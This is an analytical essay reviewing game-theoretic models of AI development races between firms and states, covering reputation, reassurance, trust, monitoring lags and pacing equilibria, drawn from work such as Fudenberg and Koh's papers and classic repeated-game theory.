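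Iran shows how a state can stay just short of building a nuclear weapon. It boasted of having everything needed for a bomb, including uranium enriched almost to weapons grade, but denied that it meant to build one. In The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, concedes that the non-proliferation regime has failed to stop several countries from getting nuclear weapons, but calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have".

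The NPT supports the claim that rivals can trade technology for restraint. It is weaker evidence that the trade would work in an AI race, because the nuclear powers already had nuclear weapons. A state that broke the treaty could join them but couldn't take the prize from them. States that complied kept their bargaining power, because they could still threaten to build a bomb decades later. In Stafford and Trager's model, by contrast, the laggard loses its bargaining power once the leader reaches transformative AI.

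### What AI rivals could share

The leader in an AI race would have to share something that the laggard values but that doesn't help it win. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) look for safety research that a country could share without helping a rival win. They ask whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give a rival an opportunity for sabotage.

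They consider two areas less risky than the rest: methods for verifying claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a developer used, and shared protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents. Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations of AI systems are riskier, because computing power can train dangerous systems as well as support safety research, and tests for biological or nuclear capabilities may reveal secrets. Some safety methods also make AI more useful, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers.

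Bucknall and colleagues also describe a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons, and both sides gained from a lower risk of accidental war.

The United States had a reason to share those designs even if it got nothing in return. A leader that shares knowledge to keep a laggard out of a race has to offer something much more valuable. In the first example with a gap of two, the laggard abandons the deal if the shared discoveries are worth just 7% less to it than discoveries of its own. Verification methods and reporting standards are unlikely to be worth that much to a state that is giving up its chance of winning. Knowledge valuable enough to keep the laggard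 in the deal would often help it compete.

A leader could instead offer the benefits of AI without the knowledge behind it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes proposals to share AI resources with states behind the frontier and to restrict trade in AI products with states that don't meet international safety standards. Stafford and Trager mention letting the laggard use the leader's systems remotely. But a leader could withdraw remote access as easily as it could stop a payment, and by then the laggard would have fallen further behind.

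*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing possible agreements by how much the first state to break one would improve its chance of winning. The smaller that gain, the more stable the agreement. By this measure, a technology-sharing deal is more stable if the laggard can resume research quickly, because the leader then gains less by breaking its word. It is also more stable if the technology is shared in small steps, as Axelrod advised.

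Nobody knows whether the present gap is in the range where a deal could work. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and notes that states' incentives to sign may depend sensitively on this lead. But Stafford and Trager's model measures the gap in discoveries, and whether a deal could work depends on the laggard's chance of winning a race from that position. A seven-month gap could be small if the milestone is ten years away, but insurmountable if the milestone is six months away.

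## Reputation and doubt about whether a rival will stop

Before a developer slows down, it has to judge whether its rival will do the same. It can see what the rival has done but not what the rival wants. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) defines a player's reputation as the beliefs that others hold about its unknown characteristics and use to predict its behaviour. Those characteristics make up the player's type. One type of developer might hold back as long as its rival does, while another never stops racing. While others are unsure of its type, a developer may find it worthwhile to give something up to look like a different type.

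### A small chance that a rival repays restraint

Suppose A and B play the two-developer game for a known number of years. Backward induction implies that they race every year. But this argument requires each developer to know that the other is ordinary, to know that the other knows this, and so on. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, instead assume that B thinks there is a small probability *q* that A can only play tit-for-tat.

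An ordinary A then has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. If A races while B holds back, B learns that A is ordinary, and both race for the rest of the game. A gains 2 once but gives up years of mutual restraint.

B has a reason to go along. It can hold back until A races, and race from then on. With *n* years left, this earns it 3*n* if A plays tit-for-tat. If A is ordinary, B may get 0 in one year, but it gets at least 1 in all the others. Its expected total is therefore at least

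$$3qn+(1-q)(n-1),$$

which is 2*qn* − (1 − *q*) more than the *n* it would get from mutual racing. However small *q* is, this advantage becomes large in a long enough game.

Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of years in which anybody races has an upper limit that depends on *q* but not on the length of the game. For the payoffs in the table, the proof guarantees that an ordinary A copies tit-for-tat while more than 2 + 6/*q* years remain. That is 62 years if *q* is 10%, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a ten-year race. But the limit is loose. In one of the paper's examples, it allows for racing in the last ten rounds, although players should race only in the last one. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the theory in an experiment and found that it predicted people's play well.

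Restraint can survive even if B is certain that A is ordinary. As long as A doesn't know that B is certain, A keeps pretending not to be ordinary, and B pretends to believe A because both benefit.

Kreps and colleagues also consider a type that prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. AI developers may find it easier to imagine a rival of this type, which is afraid of disaster, than one that can only play tit-for-tat. If each player thinks the other might be this type, they can hold back until near the end. But they may also race throughout, because this type holds back only if it expects the other to do so. The doubt must also be mutual. If everybody knows that A would rather race alone, uncertainty about B's payoffs can't prevent the unraveling.

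### A small chance that a rival likes to fight

A reputation for toughness can be just as valuable. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, study an established firm that faces a new potential competitor in one market after another. A competitor gets 0 if it stays out, 0.5 if it enters and the firm shares the market, and −0.5 if it enters and the firm starts a price war. Let the firm get 2 if the competitor stays out, 0 if they share the market, and −1 if there is a price war.

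An ordinary firm would share the last market, because it has no later competitors to deter. By backward induction, it shares every market, so every competitor enters. The economist Reinhard Selten called this the chain-store paradox, because one would expect the firm to fight early competitors to scare off later ones.

Suppose competitors see a small chance that the firm enjoys price wars. With *n* markets left, a competitor stays out if it puts this chance above (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the chance is 10%, nobody enters until three markets are left. An ordinary firm then fights the first competitor with a probability of one third. If the firm fights, the next competitor raises its estimate from 10% to 25%. Even a chance of one in a thousand keeps competitors out while more than ten markets remain.

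An ordinary firm fights because sharing even once would reveal its type and lead every later rival to enter. Fighting lowers its current payoff in exchange for higher payoffs later, so it fights only if it values the future enough. With these payoffs, it gives in at the first challenge if its discount factor is below one third.

Milgrom and Roberts reach similar conclusions when competitors suspect that the firm follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting. As this suspicion shrinks towards zero, the threat still deters competitors, but price wars become very rare. Their examples of predatory pricing include the "fighting ships" that ocean shipping companies used against new competitors in the early twentieth century, although they say it is hard to tell whether the companies wanted to deter others.

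A leading AI developer could use the same tactic. Each time a laggard tries to catch up, the leader could briefly speed up, sacrificing safety, to make the laggard and others give up. An outsider might conclude that the leader doesn't care about safety, even if it dislikes the risk and is only protecting its reputation.

The tactic becomes more dangerous when both sides have a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson find that the game then resembles chicken. In each round, an ordinary player gives in with a small probability and otherwise keeps fighting. Both may continue even when each is almost certain that the other is ordinary too. In a price war this costs them money, but in an AI race every extra round could cause a disaster.

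### When each reputation pays

A developer cannot build both reputations at once, because a pause makes it look more likely to match its rival's restraint but also more likely to give way under pressure. Whether pausing helps the developer depends on how its rival would respond to one that never stops.

In the two-developer table, B gets 1 by racing against a developer that won't stop and 0 by holding back, so it races, and A gains nothing by seeming unstoppable. Greater danger can make a reckless reputation more valuable. If mutual racing were dangerous enough to give each developer −1 instead of 1, B would hold back once it thought A was more than two-thirds likely to race, and A would get 5 by racing.

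A developer that wants mutual restraint also needs to be willing to retaliate. Tit-for-tat works because it answers racing with racing, whereas a rival could safely exploit a developer that it expects to hold back whatever happens. But retaliation can look like recklessness. If A starts racing because it sees false signs that B has raced, B may conclude that A is the type that never stops.

### Reassurance

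A developer can try to prove that it is trustworthy by accepting a loss. Suppose developer A is either trustworthy, meaning it prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, or an exploiter. If developer B distrusts A, both race and each gets a payoff of 1. If B trusts A and holds back, a trustworthy A also holds back and gets 3, while an exploiter races and gets 5. Being trusted therefore raises a trustworthy developer's payoff by 2 and an exploiter's by 4.

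Suppose A can first pause alone for a few months. If both types would lose the same amount by pausing, B learns nothing from the pause, because an exploiter would accept any loss that a trustworthy developer would. But an exploiter may lose more from a delay, since it values being ahead more. If a trustworthy developer would lose 1 by pausing and an exploiter would lose 5, only the trustworthy one pauses, and B can believe the signal.

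In Kydd's model in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd applies the model to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested it in laboratory experiments, and *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports strong support for the direction of the predicted effects.

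Kydd's condition is hard to meet when a decisive prize is at stake. Patell and Guest study such a case, in which the United States promises not to use the prize against its rivals. In their model, a rival that expects the prize to be used against it starts a preventive war. Suppose the United States would lose 10 from this war, and an aggressive government would gain 100 by dominating others. A restrained government would give up at most 10 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would give up as much as 110, because it would also gain the 100. Losses that the government bears whatever it does later therefore can't separate the two types, whether it bears them all at once or over time.

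A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its promise can reassure the rival. If the penalty is larger than 100, even an aggressive government keeps the promise, so the rival doesn't need to know which type it faces. But large enough penalties are hard to find. Voters might not punish leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer have the power to. Patell and Guest also describe a "type shift" problem, in which a government that is restrained today may have different leaders or aims once it is dominant.

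One of their proposals is to keep a large number of AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over. Americans could still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The US government could also try to make its own aggression impossible, for example with weapons that can fire only after an attack, or AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Rivals would then have to verify that these limits work and that no secret systems lack them, which nobody can currently do reliably.

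Other measures, such as giving Congress more control over first strikes, need no new technology. Patell and Guest expect any single measure to be inadequate but think several together might be enough.

A much smaller penalty should be enough to enforce a promise to slow down while no decisive prize is near. In the two-developer table, a developer gains only 2 by racing while its rival holds back, so the threat of losing a deposit worth more than 2 would deter it from racing.

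### Two firms that can stop only once

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study a race between two firms. Each advances its technology at the same constant speed until it stops for good. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, the hazard rate of a disaster depends on the more advanced of the two technologies, and a disaster wipes out all later profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning profits.

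If a firm develops for a little longer, it raises its later profits but risks losing them all. It does best to stop when the hazard rate reaches the rate at which further development raises its profits. That rate depends on where its rival is, and this leads to two dates:

- The floor is when a firm would stop if its rival had never started.
- The ceiling is when a firm would stop if its rival were level with it and had just stopped.

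When firms see each other's decisions immediately, the last firm always stops between these dates.

In one of the paper's examples, the two firms share a market, and a firm's share grows with its lead. With the example's values, a year of development raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.3 plus its rival's current market share. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year. The formulas then give these results:

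| When development ends | Years | Hazard rate by then | Chance of disaster before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best date for the firms to stop together | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

The firms would do best to stop after one year, because after that the hazard rate exceeds 0.3, and faster growth in one firm's market share only takes profits from the other. But each firm also counts the customers it could win, so both continue. Immediate observation limits how far the race goes, but in this example the firms stop only at a very dangerous point.

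The proof that no firm develops past the ceiling date works backwards from the firm that stops last. Suppose A has stopped by that date and B is still developing. B's profits now grow no faster than the hazard rate, so B does best to stop at once.

Now suppose both are still developing at the ceiling. If A stops, B sees this and stops immediately, for the reason just given, so A can end the race by itself and the two end up level. If A continues, the best it can hope for is that B stays where it is, and even then A would rather have stopped. So A stops, and so does B. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms, because each firm that stops can count on the rest to follow.

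The floor exists because, in the model, a more advanced rival makes further development more attractive by leaving more to win back. The last firm to stop therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a firm whose rival never started.

The firms can't agree to stop together before the ceiling, even if both would gain. If A expected B to stop earlier, A could continue a little longer and profit from its lead, and B could no longer respond. In equilibrium, either both stop at the ceiling, or one stops earlier and the other continues alone for a while but also stops before the ceiling.

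A higher hazard rate brings both dates forward in this model, where a firm at the ceiling can expect its rival to stop. In Tan's model, a worse disaster doesn't slow the race, because a firm that holds back expects its rival to deploy anyway.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh then let a firm learn that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped earns less as its rival pulls ahead, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, stopping first is worse than racing forever, so there is an equilibrium in which neither firm stops.

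To see how long that is, take the paper's simplest example, in which the firms have already reached the ceiling and the hazard rate *λ* stays constant. A firm's own development raises its profits at a rate *α*, its rival's development lowers them at a rate *β*, and *r* is the discount rate. Racing for ever is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

$$\frac{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}{r\alpha}.$$

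In the example, *λ* is 1 a year, *α* is 0.5, *β* is 0.25 and *r* is 0.1, so the delay must be longer than 15 years. A disaster would normally happen after about one year of racing. With the milder values *λ* = 0.1, *α* = 0.05, *β* = 0.025 and *r* = 0.05, the delay must be longer than 30 years. If each firm is sure that the other will stop when it learns the news, only an extremely long delay makes racing for ever an equilibrium.

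With shorter delays, the firms in this example always stop eventually, but each wants the other to go first because the second to stop gains a lead during the delay. So each holds out for a while, as in a price war between firms that both want to look tough. A shorter delay reduces the lead and gives each firm less reason to wait. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when the delay is short, the average time by which firms can overshoot the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to it.

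A developer may find it hard to show that it has stopped. If it publishes nothing for six months, its rivals can't easily tell whether it has given up or is training its next system in secret.

### Three zones of trust

Doubt about the rival's type does more damage than delay. Fudenberg and Koh now let each firm be ordinary with probability *p* and otherwise a type that never stops, whatever happens. *p* therefore measures how much the firms trust each other. In the same example, with an average delay of two years, the formulas give three zones:

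| Trust (*p*) | What ordinary firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | They never stop, in any equilibrium |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | They may all stop at once, or never stop |
| Above 17.4% | They may all stop at once, and are unlikely to race for ever if trust is well above this level |

When trust is low, a firm won't stop, because it is too likely to be the only one that does. When trust is moderate, a firm is willing to stop if it expects an ordinary rival to stop at the same moment, but not if it has to go first. When trust is high, going first is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise hold out. At this level of trust, the chance that two ordinary firms race for ever is at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds, where odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). At 50% trust, for example, that chance is at most about 4%.

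These thresholds are low because the danger in the example is extreme. Racing forever is worth only 1.18 times a firm's current yearly profit, while stopping together is worth 10 times, so even a small chance that the rival will also stop justifies stopping first. With the milder values and a delay of one year, a firm needs about 19% trust before it will stop first. It needs more trust because a firm that stops alone has more to lose, since a rival that keeps racing may take its profits for many years before a disaster.

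Faster news that a firm has stopped makes stopping first more attractive, because an ordinary rival follows sooner. But it also means a firm loses less by waiting for news that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If both firms wait for this reason, neither stops.

The next table shows both effects in the original example when trust is 8.3%. The payoffs are multiples of a firm's current yearly profit.

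| Average delay | Stop at once, if an ordinary rival does too | Wait for news of its stop instead | Stop first, if the rival is waiting for news | Race for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a delay of four years, waiting for news is so bad for a firm that two ordinary firms can both stop at once. With a delay of one year, each firm would rather wait, and neither wants to stop first, so they race until disaster. With a delay of six months, stopping first is better for a firm than racing forever. Delays of between about seven months and 2.3 years are harmful.

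As the delay falls below seven months, the improvement is modest at first. With a delay of six months, the probability that two ordinary firms race forever can be as high as 90%. This upper limit falls to 30% as the delay approaches zero.

The harmful range is real, but it is a weak argument against monitoring AI developers. At 8.3% trust, the chance that both firms are ordinary is 0.7%, so disaster is almost certain even if all ordinary firms stop at once. With the milder values and 30% trust, the harmful range runs from five to eleven years. If a rival stopped, a developer would probably learn of it in much less than five years.

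Trust also affects the risk of disaster in a way the thresholds don't show. An ordinary firm that stops removes only the danger it creates itself. At 50% trust, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the two firms never stops, and one such firm is enough to eventually cause a disaster.

In this model, a firm gains nothing by convincing its rival that it will never stop. Racing against such a firm is worth 1.18 to the rival and stopping is worth 0.74, so the rival races too. A reputation for toughness therefore guarantees the worst outcome for both firms, whereas in Kreps and Wilson's model it protects the established firm.

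### Uncertain danger and trust in small steps

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that both firms know the hazard rate, but real developers disagree about it. In the market-share example, suppose A uses the true rate and B thinks it is half as high. If A stops at the ceiling, B continues for almost another year. A can then no longer count on ending the race by stopping, and the proof fails. A rival that never stops need not be irrational, because it may believe that the danger is small.

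The danger also ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh consider what would happen if a dangerous technology stayed dangerous after both firms stopped. A firm would then compare its gain from further development with how fast the danger is increasing, not with how high it already is. If *λ*′ is the rate at which the hazard rate rises, the firm stops when the rate at which further development raises its profits falls to

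$$\frac{\lambda'}{r+\lambda}.$$

A high but constant danger would no longer stop either firm. In the market-share example, this expression stays below 0.4, but a firm that is level with its rival can always raise its profits at a rate of 0.8 by developing further while the rival stays where it is. The ceiling therefore disappears. Adding equal background danger at every level of technology would even prolong the race, because firms would have less future to protect.

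The model also assumes that a second firm close behind the leader does not add to the danger. If it did, a firm that stopped would make the race safer for its rival, and Fudenberg and Koh suspect that this could encourage the rival to continue longer.

Finally, firms can't build trust gradually, because they can only show good faith by stopping permanently. Kydd's trustworthy players can start with a risk they can tolerate, and Kreps and colleagues' players can renew their reputation every round. A developer that could pause for three months, and resume if its rival didn't follow, would risk much less by pausing first, but its rival would have less reason to believe that the pause would last. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms can resume, the ceiling no longer holds, and the threat of resuming could either keep them racing beyond it or help them stop well before it.

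## Two firms that can pause and resume

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg and Koh released two months after *Racing to Ruin*, firms can pause, watch their rival and start again, whereas stopping was permanent in the earlier paper.

### Speeds, safety and profits

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), while the safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g* below 1. The hazard rate is zero unless the more capable firm is above the threshold, in which case it is positive and may rise with the firm's distance above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

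If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the firms' capabilities, firm 1 earns profits at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A_1-\beta A_2}.$$

Each firm's development raises its own profits at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate *β*, so both firms gain when they advance together. Development costs nothing. The firms ignore everyone else's losses in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to support if the firms took those losses into account.

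Take *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate *r* of 3, all measured per arbitrary unit of time. If firms discount the future at 10% a year, one unit is 30 years. Profits then grow by about 3.3% a year if both firms race, and by 1.7% if both advance at the speed of the threshold.

### A follower that races and a leader that waits

Fudenberg and Koh compare two pairs of strategies. In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing profile, what a firm does depends on its position:

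- Firms that are level race until they reach the threshold and then advance with it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up.
- A firm that is behind races until it is level.
- A firm that is ahead chooses its best reply to a follower that is racing. It may wait for the follower, or it may race on.

Only the leader's speed affects the danger, and the follower has a good reason to hurry, because a leader is less willing to wait for a slow follower. A follower developing at full speed therefore does not prove that restraint has failed.

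How long the leader would have to wait depends on its lead. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.9 at any distance above the threshold, and the leader is on the threshold with a lead of *G*. If it advances with the threshold until the follower is level, and both then continue at that speed, its expected payoff as a multiple of its current profit is

$$\frac13+\left(0.4-\frac13\right)e^{-6G}.$$

Racing for ever is worth 0.345. With a lead of 0.1, waiting is worth 0.370, so the leader waits. With a lead above about 0.29, it races for ever instead. It then earns more than 2.4 times as much as the follower, and it would lose more by giving up that advantage than it loses from the danger.

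Level firms can also get so far above the threshold that they will no longer pause. The danger continues during a pause until safety catches up, so pausing is less attractive the further above the threshold they are. At a hazard rate of 0.9, they pause only if they are no more than about 0.06 above it. If they race from the threshold, they pass that point in 0.12 time units, or less than four years at a 10% discount rate. After that they race for ever, although both would have preferred never to leave the threshold.

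When the hazard rate rises with distance, a leader above the threshold may race a little further and pause later. When the hazard rate is constant, the leader either pauses immediately or never pauses.

### How dangerous racing has to be

If two level firms advance along the threshold, they face no danger and their profits grow at the rate *g*(*α* − *β*). If they race, their profits grow faster, but a constant hazard rate *λ* may end them. The two payoffs, again as multiples of current profit, are

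$$\text{pacing}=\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}=\frac{1}{2.5}=0.40,\qquad \text{racing}=\frac{1}{r-\alpha+\beta+\lambda}=\frac{1}{2+\lambda}.$$

When the hazard rate rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, which is the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the rising rate. It can be much lower than the rate the firms eventually face. In their example, the hazard rate reaches 3.2 after one time unit of racing, but the effective hazard is 0.9 because the firms discount the future heavily and may not survive that long.

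Two cutoffs determine the outcome. The lower is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) = 0.5, and the upper is (1 − *g*)*α* = 1.

| Effective hazard | Per year, at a 10% discount rate | Racing together | Pacing together | Which profile is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 0.435 | 0.400 | racing only |
| 0.6 | 2% | 0.385 | 0.400 | both |
| 0.9 | 3% | 0.345 | 0.400 | both |
| 1.2 | 4% | 0.313 | 0.400 | pacing only |

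Below 0.5, a firm can always get more than 0.40 by racing, whatever its rival does, so permanent pacing can't be an equilibrium.

Between 0.5 and 1, both profiles are Markov perfect equilibria. At 0.9, both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Fudenberg and Koh show this with a leader that starts on the threshold, 0.1 ahead of a rival that always races. The leader gets 0.345 if it races from the start, and 0.340 if it advances with the threshold until the rival is level and then races again. It would get 0.370 from the same slowdown if the rival joined in once level, so its choice depends on what it expects to happen after the rival catches up.

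When the hazard rate is above 1, the leader gains by slowing down even if the rival keeps racing. If the leader holds the frontier at the threshold, there is no danger until the rival reaches it, and at a hazard rate of 1.2 that safe interval is worth more to the leader than the lead it gives up. A strategy of always racing is then no longer credible.

Both cutoffs measure the growth a firm would give up by slowing down. In the example, racing together instead of pacing together adds 1.7 percentage points a year to both firms' growth, so they accept a hazard rate of up to 1.7% a year. Slowing down alone lowers a firm's growth by 3.3 points, so the upper cutoff is 3.3% a year. If racing together added 20 points a year to both firms' growth, they could not sustain pacing unless the hazard rate was at least 20% a year. This result is disturbing for a technology expected to bring very fast growth.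 It comes from treating the disaster as only the end of the two firms' profits.

### What threats can add

Firms using Markov strategies can't punish past conduct, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a trigger strategy, in which any departure from pacing sets off a permanent race.

If the hazard rate never exceeds the upper cutoff, the firms can pace permanently from the threshold in a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when each values pacing together at least as much as racing together. In the example, this requires a hazard rate of at least 0.5, the same cutoff as without threats. Restraint required patience in the two-developer table because a developer that broke it got a year of racing alone. Here the rival responds immediately, so breaking restraint brings no lead.

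When the hazard rate is below the ceiling, racing is a best reply to racing, so the threat is credible. Above the ceiling, the firms don't need the threat, because the pacing profile is an equilibrium without it.

Strategies that depend on history can also make firms richer at the expense of safety. If *r* + *λ* is below *α* and the hazard rate is between the cutoffs, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns, with one racing while the other waits. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they are exposed to disaster. The conditions fail in the main example, but they hold if the discount rate is 1.1 and the hazard rate is 0.6.

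Because so many strategies are possible, Fudenberg and Koh look for limits that apply to every subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount heavily enough, every equilibrium in which they start level on the threshold is a permanent race. With *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the discount rate and the effective hazard must add up to more than 5, so a discount rate of 3 is too low.

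For more dangerous technologies, they derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date. The argument has four steps:

1. A firm on the threshold can guarantee itself the value of racing.
2. It can also pause briefly. Its rival can then protect its own profits by waiting for safety, so the rival's payoff in equilibrium can't be very low. Since a disaster would end both firms' profits at the same moment, this also guarantees something to the firm that paused.
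3. The improved guarantee makes an earlier pause more attractive, which improves the guarantee at the earlier date, and so on.
4. If the risk of disaster were very high, the firms' expected profits would be too small to give both of them what they can guarantee themselves.

The proof requires a discount rate above *α* and a threshold that rises at more than half of racing speed, so it narrowly excludes the example with *g* = 0.5. A slightly higher *g* would not help much, because at a hazard rate of 0.9 a firm can still guarantee itself more by racing than by pausing, and the bound then allows as much risk as a permanent race. The bound becomes informative only for far more dangerous technologies.

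### Faster safety progress and more patience

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because firms that advance with the threshold give up less growth. At a constant hazard rate of 0.9, racing is the only equilibrium if safety progresses at less than 10% of racing speed, and pacing is the only equilibrium if it progresses at more than 55%.

If the danger instead starts from zero at the threshold and grows with distance, safety progress is less effective. When the threshold moves faster, racing firms pull away from it more slowly, so racing becomes less dangerous as well as less profitable. With the example's other values, racing remains an equilibrium at any safety speed if the hazard rate rises by less than 4 per unit of distance. If it rises by less than 2, the firms can't sustain pacing at all.

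Patience favours pacing when the danger grows during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous years. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 1.12, which is above the upper cutoff, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. With a constant hazard rate, patience doesn't change the cutoffs or the effective hazard.

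### How long a firm can hide its progress

So far, each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately. Now suppose a firm keeps each new model internal for a time *L* before deploying it. Its rival sees the model only at deployment, and the model's profits and danger also begin only then.

A firm that secretly starts racing has *L* time units before its rival can respond. By then it is (1 − *g*)*L* ahead, and since both firms race from that point on, it keeps this lead until a disaster ends the game. At a hazard rate of 0.9, counting from the moment its first extra capability reaches the market, racing in secret is worth

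$$B(L)=\int_0^L e^{-2.4s}\,ds+e^{0.5L}\int_L^\infty e^{-2.9s}\,ds=\frac{1}{2.4}-\left(\frac{1}{2.4}-\frac{1}{2.9}\right)e^{-2.4L}.$$

The first integral covers the time before the rival responds, when the racer's profits grow fastest. The second covers the open race that follows, and the factor in front of it reflects the permanent lead. With no lag, the expression equals 0.345, the value of racing together. It rises towards 0.417 as the lag grows.

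Pacing is worth 0.40, so the firms can sustain it as long as *B*(*L*) is no higher. Solving for *L* gives

$$L^*=\frac{1}{2.4}\ln\left(\frac{1/2.4-1/2.9}{1/2.4-0.4}\right)\approx 0.61.$$

At that lag, the racer is about 0.30 ahead when its rival responds, and it earns 36% more than it would with a level rival. At a hazard rate of 0.6, the longest lag that allows pacing is only 0.09. At a rate of 1 or more, any lag allows it, because a firm would hold back even if its rival never responded.

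With a discount rate of 10% a year, a lag of 0.61 is 18 years and a lag of 0.09 is 2.6 years. A six-month lag would then prevent pacing only at hazard rates between 0.50 and about 0.52. If profits, dangers and discounting all moved ten times as fast, the limits would be 1.8 years and about three months, and ordinary secrecy could determine the outcome. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by placing an outside evaluator inside the company.

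Shorter lags make pacing possible but not certain. Racing together remains a Nash equilibrium whatever the lag and however great the danger, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. Nash equilibrium is a weaker test than subgame perfection because it doesn't check what a firm would do if it found itself ahead.

Monitoring also costs nothing in this model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies two countries that must pay for it. They need enough monitoring to deter cheating, but voluntary cooperation fails once either country's monitoring costs exceed its gains from cooperating. A faster response to violations keeps cooperation possible for longer.

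### Why danger deters here but not in Tan's race

Whether greater danger discourages racing depends on whether a player can reduce that danger by holding back. In Tan's preemption race, a worse disaster doesn't make either country wait. In the pacing model, greater danger first makes pacing possible and then rules out racing.

The pacing model contains both cases. Suppose two firms are level on the threshold and one of them will race whatever happens. If the other slows to the speed of the threshold, the racer pulls ahead and creates the same danger as before. The second firm therefore faces the same threat of disaster whether it slows down or races, as in Tan's comparison between leading and following. If the hazard rate is *λ*, slowing down is worth 1/(3 + *λ*) to the second firm and racing is worth 1/(2 + *λ*). These values are 0.256 and 0.345 at a hazard rate of 0.9, and 0.083 and 0.091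 at a hazard rate of 9, so racing is better at both rates.

When the same firm starts slightly ahead, its own speed determines the danger until the rival catches up, so the firm slows down if the hazard rate is high enough. If the rival would also pace after catching up, slowing down could remove the danger permanently, so a lower hazard rate is enough to make the firm do it.

| Situation | Effect of holding back on the danger | Does greater danger favour restraint? |
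|---|---|---|
| Tan's race, where the rival deploys anyway | none | no |
| Pacing model, level with a rival that always races | none | no |
| Pacing model, ahead of a rival that always races | removes it until the rival catches up | yes |
| Pacing model, with a rival that will also pace | removes it permanently | yes |
| *Racing to Ruin*, with a rival that stops in response | ends it | yes |

A decisive prize matters because a country that waits can't respond once its rival's deployment has settled the contest, so it can't make its restraint conditional on its rival's. In the pacing model, a firm that finds its rival racing can start racing too, and the rival knows this. The firms also have profits to protect, since they can keep earning them side by side without danger.

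Safety progress is the other reason. In a version of the *Racing to Ruin* model where the danger continues after development ends, a high but constant hazard rate no longer stops the firms. The danger also continues after development ends in the pacing model, but there a pause gives safety time to catch up.

### More firms, costly safety and a final prize

With three firms, two that pace can't keep the frontier at the threshold if the third races past it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* suggests how strong the pressure to race could be. In its model, labs compete for a commercial prize, and each chooses once what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each lab spends 11% when there are two labs, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the highest the model allows, when there are four. With each additional lab, every lab has one more rival to take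 the prize from and takes into account a smaller part of the danger it creates.

This result assumes that the total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab adds its own danger instead, having more labs doesn't always make them race harder, but it still raises the overall risk in the cases the paper calculates.

One lab's restraint achieves little in that model. If one of the three cuts its research to the level that would be best for all of them together, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from an assumed 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three made the same cut. These labs choose fixed shares, so they can't make their restraint depend on what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can, and such responses would have to produce most of the further drop from 57% to 6%.

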